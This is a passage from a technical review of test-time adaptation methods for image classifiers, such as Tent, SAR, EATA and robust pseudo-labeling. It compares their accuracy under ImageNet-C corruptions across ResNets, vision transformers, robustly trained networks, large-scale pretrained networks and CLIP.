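| BN ResNet-50, severity 3 | 39.7% | 41.1% | 52.6% | – |
| GN ResNet-50, severity 3 | 54.0% | 33.1% | 56.1% | 57.4% |
| ViT-Base, severity 3 | 53.8% | 70.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |

EATA does nearly as well as SAR, though it needs 2,000 clean images for its drift penalty. EATA even helps the BN network, so adaptation can still work there when corruptions are mixed.

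The entropy filter provides most of SAR's benefit on mixed corruptions. It raises the transformer's accuracy from 16.5% to 55.2%, and the flat-minimum objective adds another 1.9 points. This objective matters more with ordered classes. On fog, for example, the GN network reaches 2.4% with the filter alone and 49.3% with both. Across all the experiments, the reset rule acted only three times, all on the transformer. One of these resets, on snow with ordered classes, raised accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1%.

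With ordered classes, SAR still lowered the GN network's accuracy from 18.7% to 7.1% on elastic distortion and from 40.4% to 23.9% on snow. The reset rule didn't help because it detects only near-certain predictions, and a network can become much less accurate without its predictions becoming near-certain.

A fourth difference is that SAR, unlike Tent, leaves the last group of layers unchanged. This might explain a discrepancy in the 2023 results, though the cause is unclear. For plain entropy minimization on the GN network with mixed corruptions, the paper reports 13.4% in its main comparison but 33.5% in its breakdown of SAR's components. The 2025 extension reports 13.4% in both places. If the 33.5% came from a run with the last layers fixed, that change alone would account for most of SAR's advantage over Tent on this network.

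On one graphics processor, SAR took 115 seconds to process 50,000 images, only slightly longer than Tent's 110. MEMO avoids gradual collapse by resetting the network after each image, but it took more than 15 hours.

### Is a strong baseline to blame?

If an accurate network has little to gain, adaptation might simply disturb what already works. Tent's results on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that uses LN, seem to support this at first. ConvNeXt has a much better baseline than the other two networks in this table and the largest loss. The table shows accuracy before and after Tent at severity 5, with ordered classes:

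| Corruption | GN ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 28.4% → 49.4% | 44.5% → 69.4% | 39.2% → 68.4% |
| Brightness | 69.2% → 70.5% | 54.7% → 76.1% | 75.6% → 79.0% |
| Motion blur | 21.3% → 19.5% | 34.0% → 58.2% | 42.5% → 14.6% |
| Fog | 33.6% → 1.8% | 47.4% → 69.3% | 50.6% → 6.6% |
| Shot noise | 19.9% → 3.3% | 6.7% → 1.4% | 52.7% → 11.9% |
| Frost | 47.4% → 21.9% | 26.3% → 12.0% | 58.3% → 5.3% |
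| **Average of all 15** | 30.6% → 22.0% | 29.9% → 47.3% | 47.7% → 29.4% |

But at severity 3, ConvNeXt starts even higher, at 65.4%, and Tent raises it to 67.5%. It improves on 13 of the 15 corruptions, by 7.5 points on average on those 13, and the overall gain is small only because snow and frost still cause large losses. Tent also raises the GN network's accuracy slightly at severity 3, from 54.1% to 55.4%, after lowering it at severity 5. Both networks have higher baselines at severity 3 and benefit more from adaptation there because the images are less damaged, so severe shift explains the harm better than a strong baseline does.

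Whether adaptation helps also depends on the type of corruption. At severity 5, Tent helps both the GN ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt on the same four corruptions (brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression) and harms both on the other 11. Low accuracy before adaptation doesn't explain the difference, since the GN network gains 21 points on pixelation, where it starts at 28.4%, but loses 25.5 points on frost, where it starts at 47.4%. These four corruptions may bias the predictions less toward one class, but neither paper tests that explanation directly.

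The transformer improves on 12 corruptions, by 24 points on average, including about 25 points on each kind of blur. It gets worse only on shot noise, snow and frost. The weights don't determine which corruptions cause failure. In the later paper, Tent fails on fog instead, despite the network's higher baseline.

Ordering the images by class does little extra damage. Tent does 3.1 points worse than on the usual stream with the GN network and 0.6 points worse with the transformer. Mixing the corruptions looks much worse, but the mixed stream is also much longer. In the other tests, the network returns to its original parameters before each new corruption, so a collapse on one can't affect the next.

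Niu and colleagues removed those resets while keeping the corruptions separate and the classes in order. With Tent, the transformer's accuracy was 32.5% on Gaussian noise, the first corruption, then fell to 0.3% on shot noise and stayed at or below 0.4% on the remaining 13 corruptions. These included brightness, where Tent reaches 76.1% if it starts from the original parameters. So a long stream can ruin an LN network even when corruptions aren't mixed, if one of them causes a collapse. Even SAR averaged only 27.4% on the GN network in this test, below the unadapted 30.6%, though it reached 60.9% on the transformer.

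The size of the update steps matters too. In the earlier survey of online methods, Tent made an older ViT-Base worse at the default learning rate and better at a rate ten times lower. But small steps alone aren't a complete solution. On shot noise with ordered classes, the SAR researchers capped the size of Tent's gradient on the transformer. A very low cap prevented the collapse but allowed almost no improvement. With a higher cap, the network still collapsed.

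### Correcting the bias directly

SAR², the 2025 extension of SAR, adds two terms to the objective, one that lowers inequity and one that lowers redundancy. It calculates both from the average features of each predicted class. It stores these averages from earlier batches, so it can work with a single image or a batch from one class.

| Test stream, severity 5 | GN, SAR | GN, SAR² | ViT-Base, SAR | ViT-Base, SAR² |
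|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered classes | 37.2% | 51.7% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| One image at a time | 34.5% | 53.8% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| Mixed corruptions | 38.3% | 43.3% | 57.1% | 61.2% |
| Ordered classes, no resets between corruptions | 27.4% | 49.3% | 60.9% | 63.4% |

SAR² improves the GN network on all 15 corruptions with ordered classes. On elastic distortion, where SAR does badly, SAR² reaches 54.0%. Its learning rate is four times SAR's on the ResNet and five times on the transformer, so large steps aren't always harmful if the class bias is limited. SAR² takes about twice as long as SAR.

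Niu and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that allows a better comparison with batch normalization. They added only the inequity term to Tent and tested it on the usual stream. Tent alone had lowered the GN network's accuracy from 30.6% to 25.1%, but adding the term raised it to 48.9%. That gain of 18.3 points over no adaptation removes 26% of the network's errors. On the BN network, Tent alone gains 24.6 points and removes 30% of the errors. The inequity term might help the BN network too, so this doesn't prove that the two can gain equally. But it suggests that much of the GN network's poor result with Tent comes from a correctable fault rather than from having nothing to gain.

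The team compared the inequity term with an older diversity penalty, like the one in SHOT, which makes the predictions in a batch cover the classes evenly. The penalty raised Tent's accuracy on the GN network only to 38.2%. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, an even spread gives each class a total probability of 0.064 across the batch, so the penalty discourages confident predictions even when they are right. The inequity term applies only to the averaged features and still allows a confident prediction for each image.

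The same group proposed the measure, designed the method and ran these tests, so independent results on other checkpoints would strengthen the case.

### When lower entropy means higher error

Tent works only if making predictions more confident also tends to make them more accurate. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, turn this into a formal condition. Let $\psi$ be the proxy loss, which the method can compute without labels, and $\ell$ the true loss, which depends on the labels. For Tent, the proxy is entropy. The condition is

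$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle\ge\alpha\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2-\zeta$$

The left side is positive when a small step that lowers the proxy also lowers the true loss. A larger $\alpha$ means stronger agreement, and $\zeta$ allows for some error in the proxy's direction.

The toy example fails this test from its first step. At $b=0$, the gradient of the entropy is −0.21, so Tent raises $b$. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is +0.39, so training on the labels would lower $b$. The alignment, which is the first gradient divided by the second, is −0.54, even though all four predictions are still correct.

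Zhou and colleagues use the condition to estimate recovery time, the number of batches a method needs after a shift before its excess error reliably stays below a target $\epsilon$. When $\zeta$ is small enough, the time grows roughly as

$$\tau\sim\frac{C_\phi}{B\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C_\phi$ measures how much the images in the stream resemble their neighbors. Halving the alignment makes recovery take four times as long. If $\zeta$ is too large, the theory can't guarantee recovery however long the method runs, because more data doesn't correct a proxy that points the wrong way.

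Similar images in a row also carry less information. In the theory, a batch of $B$ such images is worth only $B/C_\phi$ independent ones, with

$$C_\phi=1+\frac{4\sqrt{\varrho}}{1-\sqrt{\varrho}}$$

$\varrho$ runs from 0 for independent batches toward 1 for strongly related ones. At $\varrho=0.25$, $C_\phi$ is 5, and a batch of 64 counts as about 13 images. So ordered classes could slow adaptation even in a network that doesn't use batch statistics.

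To test the role of alignment, Zhou and colleagues ran Tent on ImageNet-C streams in which images of the same class were more or less clustered together:

| Clustering of classes | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy with Tent | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | +14.7 points | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.7 points | 15 of 15 |
| Stronger | 0.090 | +3.6 points | 12 of 15 |
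| Strongest | −0.028 | −12.7 points | 0 of 15 |

Tent failed where the alignment turned negative, as the theory suggests. But the experiment varied only the stream, so it doesn't separate the effects of normalization from those of the objective. The size of the alignment is also a poor predictor of Tent's gain across datasets. Tent gained 23.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, where the alignment was 0.066, but 14.1 points on CIFAR-100-C, where the alignment was 0.705.

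The theory describes successful recovery better than collapse. It assumes that the proxy loss is bowl-shaped near the starting parameters and that the method stays in that region. In the toy example, each image's entropy has the opposite shape: it peaks at a score of zero and falls on either side, so the scores can keep growing in magnitude. The theory also measures excess error relative to the parameters that minimize the proxy loss, so a method can "recover" and still be far from the accuracy that labels would allow.

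Calculating the alignment requires labels, so researchers can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one during deployment. Inequity can be calculated without labels, and in the severe-noise tests by Niu and colleagues, it began to grow faster before both the GN network and the transformer collapsed.

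## Does robust training leave less for adaptation to gain?

Robust training usually leaves fewer points for adaptation to gain. For a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of altering training images, adaptation reduces mCE by only about half as much as it does for a plain ResNet-50. But the robustly trained network loses less accuracy to corruption before adaptation, and adaptation recovers a similar share of that loss in both networks.

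### Robust ResNet-50s with new statistics

Schneider and colleagues applied BN statistics adaptation to public checkpoints that differ mainly in how their makers trained them:

- AugMix applies several chains of simple random edits to each training image and blends the results with the original.
- DeepAugment passes training images through image-to-image networks with randomly altered weights, which distorts the pictures in unusual ways.
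- Stylized ImageNet (SIN) repaints training images in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer gives away the object.
- Adversarial noise training (ANT) pits the classifier against a second network that learns to produce the most confusing noise.
- AssembleNet combines many published improvements to ResNets. Some of them change the architecture, so it is a less exact comparison.

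The table runs from the weakest baseline to the strongest. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Network | mCE before | mCE after | mCE gain | Accuracy points gained | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 19% |
| SIN | 69.3 | 59.5 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 14% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 22% |
| ANT | 63.4 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15% |
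| ANT + SIN | 60.7 | 53.6 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 11% |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 18% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 15% |
| AssembleNet | 52.3 | 50.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 4% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix, ResNeXt-101 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 15% |

(For AssembleNet, Schneider and colleagues print an mCE gain of 1.2, but their scores before and after differ by 2.2. The larger figure also fits the accuracy gain better.)

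After adaptation, all the robust networks perform better than the plain one. Four of the ResNet-50s, counting AssembleNet, perform better before adaptation than the plain network does after it.

AugMix is an exception to this pattern. It starts 11.4 points of mCE ahead of the plain network, and adaptation improves both by almost exactly the same amount, so AugMix keeps its whole lead. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) repeated part of this comparison with statistics from only 32 images. The mCE gains were 11.8 for the plain network, 10.3 for AugMix and 6.6 for DeepAugment with AugMix, so AugMix kept most of its lead there too.

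ANT shows the opposite. Adding SIN to it improves the unadapted mCE by 2.7, but both versions reach 53.6 after adaptation. The extra training seems to have provided a benefit that new BN statistics would have provided anyway. This is plausible because SIN teaches a network to cope with changes in texture and style, the kind of change that new BN statistics correct best. Similarly, Schneider and colleagues suggest that different kinds of noise shift the statistics in similar ways, so a network trained on one kind may already store statistics that suit the others.

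AugMix may avoid this overlap because, according to *AugMix* (2019), its edits preserve much of an image's "local statistics". If so, the network's stored means and variances would stay close to those for clean images, and corruption would still shift activations away from them. None of these studies tested that explanation.

Baseline accuracy alone doesn't determine the gain. DeepAugment and ANT with SIN both start at 52.6%, but DeepAugment gains 8.6 points and ANT with SIN gains 5.4. Schneider and colleagues also adapted a ResNet-50 from SimCLRv2, which is trained on unlabeled images before labeled ones. Its mCE was 72.4, nearly as bad as the plain network's, yet new statistics lowered it only to 68.0.

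The gain from adaptation also depends on the kind of robustness. Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to fool the network, and it can make a network worse on ordinary corruptions. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s had 31.1% and 23.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the plain one. Re-estimating the batch normalization statistics raised their accuracy by 15.8 and 14.3 points, and the plain network's by 9.5. On CIFAR-10-C, one adversarially trained ResNet-50 started at 79.2%, above the plain network's 74.0%, and gained 3.1 points, compared with 9.1 for the plain network.

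### Fewer points, but a similar share of the gap

To compare the shares of the gap closed, we need each network's clean error. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced DeepAugment, reports 24.2% for the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The plain network's clean error is 23.9%. The augmented training greatly improved performance on corrupted images but barely changed clean performance.

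The clean error also has to be on the mCE scale. Dividing it by AlexNet's error on each corruption and averaging the results is the same as multiplying it by about 1.29. The share of the gap closed is then

$$\frac{\text{mCE}_{\text{before}}-\text{mCE}_{\text{after}}}{\text{mCE}_{\text{before}}-1.29\,E_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean error in percent. The plain network has a gap of 45.8 to close, and the robust one has a gap of 22.3.

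Two other papers adapted the same pair of networks with learned updates. *MEMO* (2021) tested online Tent and its own method, which adapts to one image at a time. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) used robust pseudo-labeling, which trains the network on its own predictions as labels, with a loss that limits the damage from wrong ones.

| Method | mCE gain, plain | mCE gain, robust | Share of gap, plain | Share of gap, robust |
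|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 6.8 | 3.8 | 15% | 17% |
| BN statistics adaptation | 14.5 | 8.2 | 32% | 37% |
| Tent, online | 22.3 | 10.1 | 49% | 45% |
| Robust pseudo-labeling | 26.2 | 11.9 | 57% | 53% |

The gain in mCE falls by about half with every method, while the share of the gap changes by at most five percentage points. So for this recipe, the gain is smaller mostly because there is less lost accuracy to recover. We can't tell whether the same is true of SIN or ANT without their clean errors.

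MEMO also includes a control, a ResNet-50 trained with MoEx and CutMix, which mix images or internal features. This training barely helps with corruption (mCE 74.8), and Tent still gains 20.8 points. So heavy augmentation doesn't reduce the gain if it leaves the network fragile.

Robust training and adaptation partly substitute for each other. Before adaptation, training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowers the ResNet-50's mCE by 23.1 points. Updating the batch-norm statistics shrinks this advantage to 16.8 points, and robust pseudo-labeling shrinks it to 8.8. Rusak and colleagues found nearly the same drop on ResNeXt-101, from 22.1 points to 8.4. If only one of the two methods is possible, pseudo-labeling the plain ResNet-50 gives a lower mCE (50.5) than using the robust network without adaptation (53.6). Using both gives 41.7.

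A model with a strong baseline can also gain more from adaptation. RVT\*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness, has an mCE of 49.4 before adaptation, better than any ResNet-50 in the first table. MEMO improves it by 8.8 points, more than it improves the plain ResNet-50, although Tent improves it by only 2.6.

On the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, robust training doesn't clearly shrink the gains, even in percentage points. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowers a ResNet-50's error before adaptation from 63.8% to 53.2%. New batch-norm statistics then lower it by another 4.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the plain network. Tent gains 6.3 points on the robust network and 6.2 on the plain one. Across Schneider and colleagues' robust networks, the gain ranges from 1.8 points for ANT with SIN to 5.3 for DeepAugment.

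Adaptation can lower accuracy when a network has almost none to recover. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* estimated an accuracy ceiling for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10-C by training copies of it on the same corruption used in the test. For Gaussian noise at severity 3, accuracy was 33.4% before adaptation, 62.3% with new batch-normalization statistics and 87.6% with training on that noise. For brightness, the ordinary network already had 90.4% accuracy, about a percentage point below its ceiling, and new statistics lowered accuracy to 82.6%.

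### Better models finish higher but can gain less

Zhao and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more effective on better models. This seems to conflict with their other conclusion, that training practices that make a model more robust are bad for adaptation.

The first conclusion comes from ResNet-26 checkpoints saved during training with random crops and flips. A quadratic curve fit well when accuracy after adaptation was plotted against accuracy before it.

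For the second, they saved checkpoints under five augmentation policies: none; crops and flips; crops and flips with MixUp (which blends pairs of images and their labels); AugMix; and PixMix (which blends training images with fractals and other intricate pictures). They then adapted the checkpoints using Tent, SHOT or new statistics. AugMix and PixMix improved accuracy a lot before adaptation but only slightly after it, so these networks gained less from adapting. The same was true of a wider ResNet and of a compact vision transformer adapted with SHOT, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to one architecture.

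Robust augmentation reduces the benefit of adapting, but the fully trained AugMix and PixMix networks still had the best accuracy after adaptation. Someone choosing a network to deploy would therefore still want robust augmentation.

The two results fit together because longer training and stronger augmentation change different things. Longer training makes a network better at recognizing objects in general, while augmentation mainly reduces what it loses to corruption. Suppose adaptation always closes 40% of the gap between corrupted and clean accuracy. Three invented networks would then give these results:

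| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, after | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained | 60% | 30% | 42% | 12 |
| Fully trained | 90% | 50% | 66% | 16 |
| Fully trained, strong augmentation | 90% | 75% | 81% | 6 |

The network in the second row is better than the one in the first and gains more from adaptation. The network in the third row is better still but gains less than the second. Final accuracy rises with each row, and adaptation works equally well in all three.

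Real networks may not follow this rule exactly. A method that learns from its own predictions needs enough of them to be right, which is probably why SHOT could harm the weakest checkpoints.

Research from 2025 and 2026 adds a little to this. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) added random noise to the weights of its starting networks, and most existing methods then finished with lower accuracy. The paper presents this as agreeing with Zhao and colleagues. But noise in the weights damages a network in general, much as stopping its training early would, so the result is weak evidence about robust training. It also concerns final accuracy, not the gain from adaptation.

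*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) comes closer. It trained networks with the same augmentations that its adaptation method uses, and adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.1% to 77.3% on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. On ImageNet-R, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 43.3% with a public checkpoint trained with augmentation. So augmentation doesn't eliminate the whole gain, though neither dataset contains synthetic corruptions.

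### A correlation built into the arithmetic

Plotting the gain against baseline accuracy is an unreliable way to test whether fragile networks benefit more from adaptation. The gain is accuracy after adaptation minus baseline accuracy, so the baseline is on both axes. Networks with low baselines therefore tend to show larger gains even if baseline accuracy is unrelated to accuracy after adaptation.

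Take four invented networks, with every combination of two baselines and two final accuracies:

| Network | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| B | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| C | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| D | 60% | 70% | 10 |

Accuracy before adaptation and accuracy after adaptation have a correlation of 0 here. Yet on average the weaker pair gains 20 points and the stronger pair gains nothing, so the correlation between baseline accuracy and gain is −0.71.

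More generally, if accuracy varies equally before and after adaptation, and the correlation between the two is $r$, then

$$\text{corr}(\text{gain},\text{before})=-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

This is negative unless $r$ is exactly 1. Even with $r=0.8$ it is −0.32.

Medical statisticians know the problem well. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the correlation for clinical trials and note that it is usually negative. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials of blood pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial pressure seemed to benefit most, but this relationship disappeared with more suitable analysis.

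In those trials, much of the trouble came from measurement error, since a patient measured on a bad day will probably look better next time. ImageNet-C scores are based on so many images that this kind of luck has little effect, but setup mistakes can have a similar effect. In one paper, something lowered the ViT-Base's baseline to 29.9%, and almost all of that drop showed up as extra gain.

A better plot puts accuracy after adaptation on the vertical axis and accuracy before it on the horizontal axis, as Zhao and colleagues did, with a diagonal marking no change. The gain is the height above the diagonal. If the points follow a line with a slope between 0 and 1, stronger networks finish higher but gain less, while a slope above 1 means they gain more. Zhao and colleagues' quadratic fit therefore supports their claim about better models only where the curve is steeper than the diagonal.

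A numerical check that *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* attributes to Oldham is to correlate the gain with the sum of the two scores instead of with the baseline. This correlation is zero whenever the scores are equally spread out before and after, as they are for the four invented networks.

For the seven ResNet-50s in the first table (leaving out AssembleNet, because its architecture differs), the slope is about 0.73, so each extra point of baseline accuracy goes with about three-quarters of a point more accuracy after new statistics. The correlation between gain and baseline is −0.70, and Oldham's version is −0.58. Oldham's version still suggests smaller gains for robust networks, but with only seven networks, some sharing parts of a recipe, the pattern could be due to chance. The direct comparisons between the plain ResNet-50 and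 the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix are better evidence, because the gain fell with all four methods.

The arithmetic doesn't make the relationship between starting accuracy and gain negative in every set of networks. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, three larger networks started at about 53% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C and gained 12 to 13 points from new batch-normalization statistics, while three weaker ones started between 39% and 45% and gained only 4 to 6 points.

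*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* gives the clearest recent evidence that adaptation narrows differences in accuracy. It tested one network on all five severity levels of CIFAR-10-C. Average accuracy across the levels ranged from 56.5% to 86.9% before adaptation, but only from 81.4% to 90.9% with Tent. Tent removed 57% of the errors at the highest severity and 30% at the lowest, so the gain at the highest severity was larger in relative terms as well as in percentage points. But the study varied the images and kept the network fixed, so it doesn't test whether robust training reduces the gain on the same images.

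## Does adaptation still help models pretrained on very large datasets?

Adaptation usually still helps if the method learns new parameters. Recomputing batch normalization (BN) statistics no longer helps networks pretrained on billions of images, and it makes ResNet versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, much less accurate. Learned updates still cut the mean corruption error (mCE) of one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers by about a quarter. They help CLIP much less, even though its poor accuracy on corrupted images leaves plenty of room for improvement.

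### Instagram pretraining and the stored statistics

Schneider and colleagues tested BN statistics adaptation on three versions of ResNeXt-101, a relative of the ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups. One version had trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. The other two had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, with users' hashtags as rough labels, and then on ImageNet. These are their mCE scores:

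| Network | Pretraining | Stored statistics | New statistics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, 32x8d | none | 66.6 | 56.7 | −9.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, 32x8d | Instagram | 51.7 | 51.6 | −0.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, 32x48d (wider) | Instagram | 45.7 | 47.3 | +1.6 |

All three networks use BN, and the first two have the same architecture, so BN alone doesn't produce the gain. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets might reduce the need for this kind of adaptation. Instagram pictures vary a lot in lighting, sharpness and color, so the stored means and variances may already suit a wider range of images. But the researchers didn't measure whether corruption shifts the statistics of the Instagram networks less. A better fit also can't fully explain the wider network's result, because new statistics made it perform worse.

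The smaller Instagram network still has an mCE of 51.7, which leaves much room for improvement. Rusak and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later lowered it to 40.9 by adapting the network with learned updates. They concluded that self-learning, their term for methods that train a network on its own predictions, helps regardless of architecture or pretraining.

### How robust pseudo-labeling works

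Their main method, robust pseudo-labeling, treats the network's most likely class as if it were the correct label. Write $p$ for the probability that the network gives to this class. Ordinary training would minimize $-\log p$. Robust pseudo-labeling minimizes

$$\ell=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss. At $q=1$ it is simply $1-p$. Rusak and colleagues used $q=0.8$ for their main results.

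The gradient shows why this limits the damage from wrong labels:

$$\nabla\ell=p^{\,q}\;\nabla(-\log p)$$

Each image's gradient has the same direction as under the ordinary loss but is multiplied by $p^{\,q}$. An image with $p=0.9$ keeps 92% of its usual gradient, while an image with $p=0.1$ keeps only 16%. With 1,000 classes, the top prediction can easily have a probability of only 0.1, and such predictions are often wrong.

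A simpler protection is to ignore every image below some confidence threshold, but that discards data. With a ResNet-50 tested on held-out corruptions, ordinary pseudo-labels reached an mCE of 53.8 without a threshold and 51.9 with a threshold of 0.5. Robust pseudo-labels reached 49.7 using every image.

The method uses the latest version of the network to generate labels and changes only the scales and shifts of the BN layers. Rusak and colleagues also recomputed the BN statistics for every BN network except EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network with 480 million parameters. Google researchers trained EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student, a procedure in which one network labels 300 million images and another learns from those labels with noise added during training.

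The table separates the two steps. The last two columns compare the mCE after pseudo-labeling with the mCE just before it.

| Network | No adaptation | New statistics | Robust pseudo-labeling | Points from learning | Relative reduction from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 11.7 | 19% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 24% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment + AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 3.2 | 8% |
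| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 10.9 | 21% |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 28.9 | – | 22.0 | 6.9 | 24% |

(Rusak and colleagues report a gain of 6.3 for EfficientNet-L2 because they start from its originally published score of 28.3. Their own copy scored 28.9.)

Instagram pretraining removed the gain from new statistics but barely changed the gain from learning. Even EfficientNet-L2 improved by about the same proportion as the plain ResNeXt-101. EfficientNet-L2's error on clean images is 11.8%, so adaptation closed about half the gap between its corrupted and clean performance. By contrast, the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix still gained from new statistics but gained relatively little from learning, perhaps because its training had already taught it to recognize damaged images.

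On these corruptions, adapting to unlabeled test images also closes most of the gap between the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images and the plain one. Before adaptation, the pretrained model is 14.9 points ahead. Re-estimating the batch-norm statistics reduces the lead to 5.0 points, and robust pseudo-labeling reduces it to 2.3.

### Did extra passes or tuning produce the difference?

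The two studies differ in more than learned parameters. Rusak and colleagues also adapted most networks over several passes through the test images and searched for good settings. Either the extra passes or the search could have produced the gains.

Extra passes of adaptation account for very little of the gain. On the held-out corruptions, the Instagram ResNeXt-101 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 47.4 with re-estimated batch-normalization statistics. One pass of robust pseudo-labeling lowered this to 39.9, and a second lowered it only to 39.3. EfficientNet-L2 was adapted for just one pass because more would have taken too much computation.

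Whether adaptation helps these models depends on tuning. The researchers chose the learning rate and number of passes using labeled images with four other corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, oversaturated color and spatter. For EfficientNet-L2, they used three of these. The best learning rate lowered its mCE on those three from 25.5 to 21.4, but a rate ten times higher raised it to 58.2. The Instagram ResNeXt-101 was less sensitive to tuning, but entropy minimization at the highest rate still raised its mCE from 47.4 to 58.6 after one pass and to 84.3 after four.

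So a bad learning rate could easily have hidden the gain. But tuning can't explain the contrast with BN statistics adaptation, which has no learning rate. When Rusak and colleagues recomputed the Instagram network's statistics, they also found no benefit (51.7 before, 51.8 after). The gain comes from the learned scales and shifts.

The tuning makes the results somewhat optimistic. The researchers tuned on ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions, which use the same 50,000 photographs as its test corruptions. To tune a network this way, someone deploying it would also need labeled images with roughly similar damage.

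### Where self-learning didn't help

Rusak and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 from BigTransfer, a family of networks built for large-scale pretraining. Robust pseudo-labeling lowered its mCE only from 55.0 to 54.4, and entropy minimization raised it to 56.4. This result is an exception to the same paper's claim that self-learning works regardless of architecture.

BigTransfer networks use group normalization (GN), which may be why they respond poorly to adaptation. In a small ResNet, entropy minimization reduced error on CIFAR-10-C from 25.8% to 13.1% with batch normalization, but only from 18.6% to 18.0% with GN. Both versions were trained only on CIFAR-10, so large-scale pretraining can't explain the difference. However, methods such as SAR have produced larger gains on other GN networks, so BigTransfer might also respond to a better method.

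Adaptation sometimes failed on EfficientNet-L2 too. Rusak and colleagues built a harder test, ImageNet-D, from paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and other kinds of picture. Robust pseudo-labeling lowered the network's error on clip art from 45.0% to 37.9% but raised it on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. They attribute the increase to poor pseudo-labels, since the network's error was already so high before adaptation. But the plain ResNet-50 started with an even higher error on infographics, 89.6%, and improved to 85.1%. Unlike the ResNet-50, EfficientNet-L2 kept its stored batch-norm statistics, which might matter, but the paper doesn't test that.

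### CLIP and new statistics

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of images and their captions. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training brings the vector for a picture close to the vector for its caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a toucan". If $z$ is the image vector and $t_k$ the text vector for class $k$, the probability of that class is

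$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(t_k,z)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(t_j,z)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how confident the predictions are. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labeled examples of the classes. Once the text vectors are fixed, the image encoder works like any other classifier, and ordinary adaptation methods can update it.

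Döbler, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models*, first tried adapting the batch-norm statistics of two of CLIP's ResNets. This raised the average error from 50.2% to 74.1% for the ResNet-50 and from 46.8% to 71.0% for the ResNet-101. In an earlier test by the same group, adapting the statistics had cut an ordinary ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C from 82.0% to 68.6%.

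These CLIP averages cover many datasets, most of which contain no synthetic corruption, so they don't measure how much new statistics harm CLIP on ImageNet-C. Döbler and colleagues suspect that the stored statistics work better because CLIP was trained with much larger batches and a wider range of images. The class mix could also contribute. Several of the datasets contain only pets, cars or aircraft, and Burns and Steinhardt showed that new statistics can remove useful information when the classes in a batch differ from those in training. In either case, new statistics can help or harm a BN ResNet-50, depending on how it was trained.

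### CLIP transformers on corrupted images

CLIP's vision transformers avoid this problem because they use layer normalization. Döbler and colleagues adapted them with six methods, updating only the image encoder and never resetting the models between corruptions. CMF extends ROID by filtering the adapted weights over time, and ETA is EATA without the penalty for drifting from the original weights.

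The next table gives error rates on ImageNet-C. On clean ImageNet, the error is 31.7% for ViT-B/16 and 24.5% for the larger ViT-L/14.

| Method | ViT-B/16, shuffled | Share of gap closed | ViT-L/14, shuffled | Share of gap closed | ViT-B/16, class order | ViT-L/14, class order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.8% | – | 58.6% | – | 73.8% | 58.6% |
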